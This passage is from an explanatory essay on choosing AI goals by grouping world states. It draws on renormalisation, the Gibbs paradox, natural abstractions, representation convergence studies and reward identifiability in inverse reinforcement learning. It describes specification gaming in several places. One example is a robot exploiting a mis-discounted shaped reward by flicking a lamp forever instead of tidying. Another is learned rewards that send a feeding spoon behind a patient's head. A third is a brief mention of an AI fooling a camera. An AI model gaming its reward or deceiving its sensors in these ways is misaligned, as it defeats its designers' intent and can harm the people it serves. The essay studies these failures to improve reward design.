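with an upper limit for states that the system can't reach in time. They apply it to a particle moving at random around a ring of 50 sites. If t is 10, the particle can't get more than 10 sites away, so distant sites belong in different groups. If t is 1,000, the particle could be almost anywhere. The distances then range only from 3.87 to 3.96, close to the value of 3.91 that they would all have if every site were equally likely. The whole ring could reasonably be one group.

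So the dynamics determine the groups only after someone has chosen the time scale t, as Schulman and Gaveau acknowledge. Physicists often choose t based on how quickly their instruments take readings. A goal has no such instrument, so its designer would have to decide whether differences that last an hour, for example, should count.

### Details that fade at larger scales

The renormalisation group is a method for finding which features of a system still matter when we look at it less closely. It combines small parts into larger ones, rescales the result to compare it with the original, and repeats. A difference is called relevant if it grows under this procedure, irrelevant if it shrinks, and marginal if it stays the same size.

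A particle hopping along a line is a simple example. Under one rule, it moves one site left or right at each step, with equal probability. Under another, it stays where it is 75% of the time and otherwise jumps two sites in either direction, with equal probability. Under both rules, the movement per step has a mean of zero and a variance of one. After one step, the rules are easy to tell apart, because the chance of finding the particle at its starting point is 0% under the first and 75% under the second. After 100 steps, that chance is 8.0% under both.

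Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, explains why this happens. Each round of renormalisation adds two independent copies of the movement and divides the total by √2. Repeating this turns many different distributions into the same bell curve. Small departures from the curve come in different orders, k, and each round multiplies a departure of order k by 2^(1 − k/2):

| Feature of the movement | k | Factor per round | Type |
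|---|---|---|---|
| average | 1 | 1.41 | relevant |
| spread | 2 | 1 | marginal |
| lopsidedness | 3 | 0.71 | irrelevant |
| weight of the tails | 4 | 0.5 | irrelevant |

The two hopping rules have the same average and spread, and neither is lopsided. They differ in their tails, but seven rounds (128 steps) reduce that difference to less than 1% of its original size. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) illustrates the same effect in two dimensions, with one particle hopping in a square pattern and another in a triangular one.

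*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) examines how well an observer could recover the hopping rule from observations. The model has seven parameters, one for each hop from three sites left to three sites right. After a single step, all seven are equally easy to measure. After several steps, three combinations of them are easier to measure than the rest: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and how fast they spread. The other four combinations become harder and harder to measure. The same group found a similar pattern in a 13-parameter model of a magnet near its critical temperature. When they looked at fewer and fewer of its sites, only the temperature and the magnetic field stayed easy to infer.

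This is a strong reason to ignore the details of the hopping rule if we only care where the particle is after many steps. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) says the other details become "irrelevant for prediction of long-time behavior". "Irrelevant" is a technical term here, and what counts as irrelevant depends on the scale at which we look. Someone who had bet on the first hop would care a great deal about these details. Machta and colleagues found no such ranking of the parameters in either model when they observed it in full detail.

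### One gas or two

The groups also depend on what people can do. Schulman and Gaveau mention that one observer may treat all carbon as the same while another separates carbon-12 from carbon-14. The difference hardly matters to someone burning charcoal, but an archaeologist needs it to date the charcoal. An older puzzle, the Gibbs paradox, shows that such a choice can change the entropy physicists assign to a process.

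Suppose a box has two equal chambers, each containing one mole of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the wall between them and the gases mix. If the gases are different, the entropy rises by

ΔS = nR ln 2 = 2 × 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 11.5 J/K

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. If the gases are the same, the entropy doesn't change. The formula doesn't depend on how different the gases are, so the increase would be 11.5 J/K even for two gases that were almost identical, and then suddenly zero for two that were exactly alike.

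Jaynes credits the explanation to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, who argued in the 1870s that the entropy change depends on what it takes to restore the original state. Two different gases have to be separated again, with each kind of molecule back in its own chamber, but with one gas it is enough to put the wall back, because the description doesn't include which chamber a molecule came from. Corti similarly argues in *Comment on "The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles"* that thermodynamics itself doesn't require the change to be zero for identical gases, and that the zero comes from an implicit assumption.

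Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, which differ only in that one dissolves in an undiscovered element called Whifnium. Until someone discovers Whifnium, treating all argon as the same gives the right answer for every measurement anyone can make. After the discovery, experimenters can build a piston that only one kind of argon can pass through, so the other kind pushes against it. With a second piston that does the opposite, they can get useful work from the mixing. At 300 kelvin, mixing one mole of each kind would provide about 3,500 joules.

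Two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. If one of them doesn't know about the two kinds of argon, the pistons will appear to turn heat entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Jaynes advises looking for a missing variable before announcing that the law has failed. Similarly, if an AI keeps achieving things that seem impossible in its designer's description of the world, the description has probably merged states that the AI can tell apart.

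Jaynes thinks entropy represents human information about the microstate, a view many physicists reject. Goldstein and colleagues argue that thermodynamic entropy doesn't measure an observer's ignorance, and Shalizi and Moore joke that on such a view an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. Jaynes answers such objections by saying that the number of fish you catch is an objective fact, even though it depends on how much you know about fish. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both views leave some freedom in choosing the macrostates.

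The argon example supports having a goal ignore a difference as long as nobody can use it. But a more capable AI might later be able to use the difference by building the equivalent of a Whifnium piston. People can also care about differences they can't use.

### What prediction leaves out

Suppose a fire destroys an archive that held either the only testimony from the survivors of a massacre or unused tax forms with the same weight of paper and ink. There are no copies, and everyone who knew what was inside is dead. The ash has the same mass, temperature and chemical composition in both cases. The two macrostates are the same and have the same future, so merging the two cases does not make predictions less accurate. Yet many people would say that something important was lost in the first case and not in the second.

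The microstates probably still differ, because the arrangement of the ink must have slightly affected the smoke and the light. A reward defined on complete microstates could in principle use this difference, but no practical model contains that much detail. A reward defined on macrostates would need an extra variable to record what the archive had held. Adding that variable is like splitting Maurice's "home" according to whether he had refused the mountains, and it raises the same question of whether the distinction should count.

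A loss nobody will ever notice may not really be a loss, but that is a claim about value, and lumpability can't support it. The question is also more urgent before the fire, when the testimony could still be saved for people to read. If an AI's goal described the archive's contents only as ten tonnes of paper, the AI would work as hard to save tax forms as to save the testimony.

Starting Shalizi and Moore's procedure from what people value would help here. If the first set of variables includes what a reader could learn from the documents, the two archives start out in different groups. But the procedure also merges states when the difference between them predicts nothing, and that difference could matter. For example, a headache today may have no effect on anything anyone measures a year from now. If the measurements are a year apart, the procedure would then merge the states with and without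 the headache, even though the headache hurts today.

A designer can therefore borrow the half of the procedure that adds variables, but not the half that removes them. If the cat's position helps predict whether the shelves stay tidy, the model should include it. If people care about a variable, the goal should keep it even when it predicts nothing. The two questions have separate answers:

| | People care about it | People don't care about it |
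|---|---|---|
| Helps predict what happens next | whether the shelves are tidy | where the cat is |
| Doesn't help | what a burned archive held | which of two identical plates was on top last year |

The same gap affects proposals to limit an AI's impact by penalising changes to a coarse-grained description of the world. If the description records only the weight of the paper, the AI could replace the testimony with tax forms without penalty.

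## Taking candidates from natural abstractions

In physics, someone has to decide what to measure before the dynamics can determine the groups. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that this choice is more constrained than it seems. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a fairly small set of useful summaries, and that many different learners will end up using the same ones. For example, a person, a robot and a future AI would all think in terms of trees, shelves and temperatures, and ignore the positions of individual atoms. If the hypothesis is right, a goal stated in these summaries would ignore most of the details it should, without anyone having to list them.

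### Three claims

The hypothesis combines several claims that need different evidence. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) separate them in detail in *Natural Abstractions*. Three of these claims matter most for choosing a goal.

The least controversial claim is that good summaries exist, such as the temperature and density of a gas. They exist for machines too, since we can usually predict what a computer does by treating its chips as logic circuits and ignoring the electrons.

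A bolder claim is that different learners converge on the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out the effects of single hairs before they reach the mouse. The same is true for almost any other agent that has to deal with the cat from a distance, whatever that agent wants.

Convergence also requires the summaries to be fairly distinct from each other. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a rotating gear, which has a speed and a temperature. A learner could track the two separately, or track only a mixture of them, such as the speed plus half the temperature. A learner tracking that mixture could not distinguish a gear with speed 10 and temperature 20 from one with speed 15 and temperature 10, but a learner tracking the speed plus a third of the temperature could. If learners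 used different mixtures, they would group the states differently, leaving no common set of groups for a goal to use.

The last claim is that human concepts are among the shared summaries. If it were false, AI systems might all share concepts that people don't understand. One piece of evidence for the claim is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That is far too few to rule out all the strange things a word could mean, so babies must already have a short list of candidate meanings. However, an AI could have the concept of a tree without caring about trees.

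### Two conditions and a theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version of a shared summary. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose a learner observes two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
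- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. Anyone can estimate it from a small chunk of the gas, and once they know it, learning the detailed state of one chunk barely helps them predict the state of a distant one.

The main theorem is that if a variable M makes the parts independent, and a variable R can be read from each part, then R is a function of M.

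The proof is short when the variables take discrete values. For any value m of M, let p be the probability that R = r given M = m. Because R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), R = r exactly when f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r. Given M = m, these two events are independent, and each has probability p. So p = p × p, which means that p is either 0 or 1. The probabilities of R's possible values add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1, and knowing M therefore tells us R.

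For example, let a, b and c be the results of three separate tosses of a fair coin, and let X₁ = (c, a) and X₂ = (c, b). The two parts share only c.

| Summary | Makes the parts independent | Readable from each part |
|---|---|---|
| c | yes | yes |
| c and a | yes | no |
| a, b and c | yes | no |
| a and b | no | no |
| a constant | no | yes |

Only c meets both conditions. Every summary in the table that makes the parts independent also contains c, as the theorem requires. Nothing beyond c can be read from both parts. If f₁(c, a) always equals f₂(c, b), then changing a can't change f₁, because it doesn't change f₂. Likewise, changing b can't change f₂, so the shared value depends only on c.

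The natural latent therefore keeps c and drops a and b. A goal that depends only on this latent divides the eight possible states into two groups of four.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. We know only that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it can be read from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so by the theorem it is a function of Bob's.

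They also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would be enough. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, he can't learn anything more about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he picks, she must be able to determine it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two switches agree 90% of the time, and all four combinations sometimes occur. The only quantity we can determine with certainty from either switch alone is a constant, which doesn't explain why the switches usually agree.

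Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors. Let ε_med be the number of bits of information that the parts still share once we know M, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty, in bits, that remains about R after seeing only one part. The uncertainty about R given M is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

They work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. M is the bias, and R is whether most of the first batch came up heads. The tosses are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about R on average. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 6% of coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half.

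The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so it helps to combine them. For example, treating 1,000 rolls of a loaded die as two batches of 500 gives a better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also aims to show when two people will organise the same information in the same way, but it starts from the questions they want to answer. The essay *Condensation* explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to write and tag the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible, however much text is stored and however much thinking the clerk has to do.

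In the coin example, the two questions are "What is X₁?" and "What is X₂?" The table shows how many bits the clerk has to fetch under three arrangements.

| Notebooks | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| one containing a, b and c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| one for each question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| c tagged with both questions, a with the first, b with the second | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last arrangement is the best possible in every column, because the answers contain two, two and three bits of information. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. In the formal theory, the notebooks are latent variables and their length is their entropy, roughly the average number of bits needed to record them. A notebook can also rely on others, so one on fluid mechanics doesn't have to explain differential equations if the clerk always fetches another notebook on those with it.

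His main theorem is that any two nearly perfect condensations of the same questions must approximately match, variable for variable. So two people who organise the answers well can translate between their concepts.

A natural latent for the coin example contains only c, whereas a condensation also keeps a and b, each labelled with the question it helps answer. This makes condensation more useful for choosing a goal, because a designer can still decide that a matters and b doesn't. The designer also chooses the questions, and can choose them to reflect what people care about.

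Perfect condensations don't always exist either. Suppose there are three switches, with one question about each. The first two are set at random, and the third is on exactly when the other two differ. Each switch holds one bit and any two hold two bits, so no two questions can share a notebook with anything in it. The notebooks for all three questions would then contain three bits, but the three switches together hold only two. *Condensation* also notes that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, which matters a great deal to real learners.

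### Different purposes

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners converge on the same abstractions only when they are already similar. A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while one with a black-and-white camera may not. A system with plenty of memory can store what to do in every situation instead of forming concepts.

The essay's best example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Two systems see the whole grid, can flip any pixel, and have to use short programs. They differ only in how they score points. The first gets points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, so it will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The second gets points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the four-by-four square in the middle, so it will probably develop the concepts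 "edge" and "middle".

In the comments on the essay, a defender of the hypothesis accepts that weak or narrow systems will learn different concepts, but expects them to draw on the same limited set. The defender argues that a more capable system needs nearly all of that set, because doing without it would take vastly more data or computation. For instance, people can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Another commenter adds that if the two systems played on the same grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other will do next.

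This is a good reply about understanding, because a capable AI that lives among people has strong reasons to model what they care about. But while shared concepts may help us state a goal, we still have to choose the goal. In the game, the two systems' goals require opposite colours on 18 of the 36 pixels, and would still do so after each system had learned all of the other's concepts.

### Which parts, and whose predictions

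The mathematics starts with the world already divided into parts, and a different division can give a different answer. Jenner and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If we describe the particles by their two positions, each position reveals which side both are on, so this information is redundant. If we instead use their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists also do, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

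The obvious parts of the world to use are arguably those far apart in space or time, which Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind. Using them would favour the two positions. Jenner and colleagues allow that practical cases may often have one sensible choice, but call the idea extremely speculative. The dependence on this choice is partly an advantage for a designer, because it offers another way to influence what the goal keeps.

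The translation theorem also assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Suppose Bob wrongly believes the c in X₁ and the c in X₂ come from separate coin tosses. He then thinks the two parts are already independent, so he needs no latent variable, and Alice's c isn't a function of anything in his model.

It may not matter much if an AI only predicts better than people do. Suppose it discovers that a and b are also connected. As long as c can still be read from each part, the theorem applies to the AI's own predictions, and whatever it uses to explain the connection between the parts must still determine c. The theorem no longer applies if c can't be read from both parts. For example, if c is whether the kitchen lamp is on, as seen by two cameras, an AI that learns to fool one camera makes c unreadable from that camera.

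Even if a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may be infeasible to compute. Jenner and colleagues mention functions that are easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse, such as those used in cryptography. If such a function is reversible in principle, its output contains all the information in the input, but nobody can feasibly recover it. An AI's model could in principle contain "the owner is safe" in this scrambled form. Researchers have developed versions of information theory that account for limits on computation, but it is unclear how much of the theory of natural abstractions would still hold under them.

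Perhaps the biggest gap is that no theorem shows that learners will adopt natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a learner with limited capacity should favour a natural latent because it is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts. They add that it is also the largest variable that each part reveals, which should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input. These are reasons to expect convergence, but whether it happens is an empirical question. In 2023, Jenner and colleagues complained that the research programme had still not led to any major experiments, almost two years after they were announced.

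### Do trained models share representations?

Other researchers have since measured convergence by comparing the representations of different neural networks. A network's representation of an input is a long list of numbers, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues hypothesized that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

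Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten images. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. For one typical pair of models, the overlap was 13.5%, which is far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differed.

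Some measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. For example, a network with more layers offers more opportunities for a match by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. The correction lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how much the models agree on each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which items belong near each other, but there is much less evidence that the overall layout converges.

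In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement isn't only local. Using the same models and images, they connected all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of links and counted the links that the vision and language models shared. This overlap also rose with model size, and its correlation with the overlap between neighbours was 0.968 across the 204 pairs. However, the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. At least 512 of its 1,023 links are therefore local, so the two measures were bound to be related.

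Their results on distance are more informative. They gave a shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. When a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's credit to 37%, the scores fell to 35–39% of their original values. When a mismatch of 1% cut the credit by the same amount, the scores fell to less than 6%. So the models agree much more about which things are similar than about how similar they are. A partition needs only the groups, but a reward must also specify how much better one group is than another.

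A thousand images is also a small collection. If only two of them show cars, any two reasonably good models will pick one car picture as the nearest neighbour of the other. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same test images but searched for neighbours in much larger collections.

| Items to search | Overlap of the ten nearest | Overlap of the single nearest |
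|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With more cars to choose from, a vision model may pick one photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew, so the drop isn't just due to having more items. Agreement between images and text also stayed stable when the comparison always covered the nearest 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that among the newest language models, better ones no longer match vision models more closely.

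This is fairly encouraging for a goal that depends on the difference between a cat and a kitchen shelf, but less so for one that depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a shelf is tidy or only looks tidy from the front.

These experiments also don't show that the agreement comes from the world itself, since people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they tend to photograph and write about the same things. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models can't be given fully independent training data, although untrained networks show almost no similarity. For human goals, it may be enough that AI systems learn human categories from human data. But if that is where the agreement comes from, there is less reason to expect it to last if future systems learn mostly from their own experiments.

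Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Lives, Shared World*, come closer to separating the effect of the world from the effect of shared training data. They trained 20 vision models, each on video recorded by a different person. Eight of the people were in their own kitchens, eight were walking through different cities, and four recorded about a week of daily life. The models had to fill in missing pieces of one view using another view of the same scene. When shown two new views of a scene, models trained on different people's videos tended to match the same points. This suggests that models can converge without shared recordings, but the evidence covers only the geometry of space, and all 20 models had the same architecture and training task.

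Measurements can also miss real agreement. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares small networks that differ only in their random starting values. It found that these networks spread the same features across their neurons in different ways, so almost no neuron in one closely matched a neuron in another. In the networks with 16 or 32 neurons, the match improved greatly after a second network separated the features.

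All of these experiments test whether models agree, but none tests whether what they agree on satisfies mediation and redundancy. The results therefore support the general idea of convergence more than Wentworth and Lorell's account of it.

### Details that exist in only one place

Even perfect convergence wouldn't guarantee that the shared summaries contain what people value. Suppose the tidying robot has one camera on the left shelf and another on the right, and both also show whether the lamp is on. This is the coin example again, with the lamp as c and the shelves as a and b, so the natural latent is the state of the lamp. A goal built on that latent would depend on the lamp, which the owner wants the robot to ignore, and not on the shelves, which she cares about.

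The obvious reply is to compare different parts. If two cameras point at the left shelf from different angles, both pictures show whether it is tidy. Most things people value leave many traces like this. For example, someone's movements, their messages and what their friends say about them all show whether they are alive. Some human values might even be natural abstractions, since people discuss fairness and kindness in so many places. Jenner and colleagues call this an especially fortunate possibility, in which even fairly crude alignment methods might work.

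But the owner could choose the right cameras only because she already knew she cared about the shelves. Some valuable things also leave very few traces, such as pain that someone hides or the only copy of the survivors' testimony in the archive. Condensation can keep these details if someone asks about them, but it doesn't determine which questions are worth asking.

Redundancy is therefore better evidence that an AI's model will contain a variable than that the variable matters. If people care about something that exists in only one place, the designer has to make sure that the AI's model includes it. Sometimes people can also make the information redundant, for example by scanning the testimony and storing copies elsewhere, which would also protect it from the fire.

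## Finding out which differences the reward data leave open

A person guides a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry coffee across a kitchen. Every recorded path curves around a corner where someone is sitting at a laptop. These paths are consistent with a goal of avoiding the laptop, the person, or both. More recordings from the same kitchen won't distinguish between these goals, because the laptop and the person are always in the same place.

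Reward data often have this problem. A demonstration shows what someone did, but not which features of the scene they would ignore. To learn that the laptop doesn't matter, the robot would have to see people carry coffee right past it. Comparisons have the same weakness, since they don't record people's reasons.

### When the gaps matter

Skalse and colleagues use invariance partitions to test whether such gaps matter. A data source groups together the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data, and an application, such as planning a path, groups together those that lead to the same result. The data are sufficient if the data source's partition refines the application's, meaning that every group of the data source lies inside a single group of the application. If f(R) is the data that a reward function R produces and g(R) is the result of using it, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must always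 imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose the kitchen has a short route past both the laptop and the person, and a long route that avoids them. In an office, the laptop and the person are at separate desks, and there are routes past both, past only one of them, and past neither. The robot takes the shortest route that avoids whatever its reward penalises.

| Reward penalises being near | Kitchen route | Office route |
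|---|---|---|
| neither | short | past both |
| the laptop | long | past the person only |
| the person | long | past the laptop only |
| both | long | past neither |

Kitchen recordings don't distinguish between the last three rewards. This is harmless if the robot stays in the kitchen, where all three lead to the same route. But in the office, a robot that has learned to avoid only the person will carry coffee past the laptop.

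Filling the gap requires different data, because anything computed from the kitchen recordings is also the same for all three rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither of two data sources refines the other, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most sources have similar gaps within a single environment.

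### Potential shaping

Some rewards produce the same behaviour even in every possible situation. The best-known example is potential shaping, which uses the discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies future rewards once for each step of delay. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the task. Potential shaping then changes the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ to

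R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose the tidying robot's world has three states: messy with the lamp off, messy with the lamp on, and tidy, which ends the task. The owner's reward is 10 for tidying, whether the lamp is on or off. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 when the room is messy with the lamp on and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Owner's reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
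| switch the lamp on | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| switch the lamp off | 0 | 0 − 5 | −5 |
| tidy with the lamp on | 10 | 0 − 5 | 5 |
| tidy with the lamp off | 10 | 0 − 0 | 10 |

If the lamp is off at the start, tidying immediately earns 10 under both rewards. Switching the lamp on first earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the owner's reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. That term is the same whatever the robot does, so the best behaviour doesn't change.

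The cancellation depends on the exact discount factor. If Φ is 1,000 instead of 5, switching the lamp on gives a reward of 900 and switching it off gives −1,000. With γ at 0.9, these cancel. But if someone reuses this reward with γ at 0.89, each on-off cycle gives 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, and the robot does best by flicking the lamp forever and never tidying. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found more generally that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

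### What demonstrations and comparisons determine

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from someone's behaviour. What it can recover depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions. If they always take a best action, the data show which actions are best in the states they visit, but little about how much better those actions are. The reward in states they never visit can vary widely and still fit the data.

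Occasional mistakes can make demonstrations more informative. Researchers often assume that people choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects IRL to older work in economics, writes the relationship as

log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π is the probability of choosing an action in state s, and Q is the value of taking it, including future rewards. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the choices reveal only differences in value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that when rewards depend only on the state and the action, demonstrations therefore determine them up to potential shaping.

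Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards also depend on an action's outcome, shifting reward between the possible outcomes doesn't affect the data, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the robot tosses plates onto a shelf and half of them break. A reward of 10 for a safe landing and −10 for a broken plate averages zero, but so does −10 for a safe landing and 10 for a broken plate. Demonstrations with this robot can't distinguish the two. With a better gripper that lands 90% of the plates safely, a toss would average 8 points under the first reward and −8 under the second.

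This is why Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is harmless if the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but that the reward is not guaranteed to work elsewhere.

Comparisons between paths can determine more. The table summarises what stays open even with unlimited data.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| a perfect demonstrator's paths | any change that keeps the same actions best in the states visited |
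| a noisy demonstrator's choices in every state | potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's outcomes |
| noisy comparisons of complete paths | potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for steps that are never reachable |
| noisy comparisons of pieces of paths | only the rewards for impossible steps |
| error-free comparisons of pieces of paths | at least the scale of the reward, and rewards for impossible steps |

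Comparing pieces is so informative partly because the pieces can include single steps and an empty path, which is worth zero. The empty path fixes the constant that comparisons between language model answers leave open.

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two paths are in value, while perfect answers show only their order. Suppose someone always prefers a tidy shelf to a half-tidy one, and a half-tidy one to a messy one. The robot can't infer from this ranking whether to choose an action that is sure to leave the shelf half-tidy or one that is equally likely to leave it tidy or messy.

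### Limited data and imperfect people

These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. Real people don't make mistakes according to a simple formula, and the choice of formula affects what the data determine about the reward. For instance, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a reward is easier to identify if people judge each path by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour than if they judge it by its total reward.

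Learning people's habits and goals together doesn't solve this problem either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that if the learning method favours the simplest joint explanation, unsatisfactory explanations always remain. One is that people wanted exactly what they did, including their mistakes.

Even with a correct model of the labeller, a large dataset can leave a lot open. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for three simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task, with labels generated from a known true reward. The learned rewards ranked more than 92% of new pairs correctly, but robots trained on them did much worse than robots trained on the true reward:

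| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| feeding a patient | 60% | 99% |
| scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face, so moving it backwards also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured moving it backwards, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles, but this requires someone to specify which inputs are irrelevant.

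### Asking a language model what matters

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses spoken-style instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop", to identify which parts of the state matter. A robot arm delivers a mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Given the instruction, the language model GPT-4o marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list of marks is the mask, m.

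Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

J = L_IRL + λ L_mask

L_IRL is small when the demonstrated paths are probable, assuming that people choose paths with probability proportional to e^(total reward). L_mask is the average over demonstrations of

Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where ℓ is the instruction and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. If number j is relevant, 1 − mⱼ is zero and there is no penalty. If it is irrelevant, any change in the reward adds to the penalty. In the kitchen, penalising closeness to the person explains the paths as well as penalising closeness to the laptop does. Under the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", however, only the reward that depends on the person's position incurs this penalty.

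A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. Hwang and colleagues compared the two approaches, along with a model that received the instruction but no mask. They simulated people who cared about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences after excluding the case where nothing matters. They mainly measured how often a learned reward gave the higher score to the better of two new paths.

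With perfect masks, the penalty and deletion both beat the model without a mask. With masks from the language model, the penalty still worked well, but deletion did poorly, especially with more demonstrations. The model without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the penalty, and deletion needed up to 33% more.

Hwang and colleagues also tested vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". Another language model, GPT-5, compared each demonstration with the shortest path between the same points and rewrote the instruction to explain the difference. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The researchers then measured the masks' precision, the share of numbers they marked relevant that were relevant, and their recall, the share of relevant numbers that they marked.

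| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| vague, then rewritten | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| clear | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Rewriting improved precision, but recall dropped slightly, possibly by chance. Recall was perfect for clear instructions, which is encouraging, but each of these preferences involved only one feature. The prompt also contained hints, such as using horizontal distance for bulky objects like a person, so the researchers had already made part of the choice.

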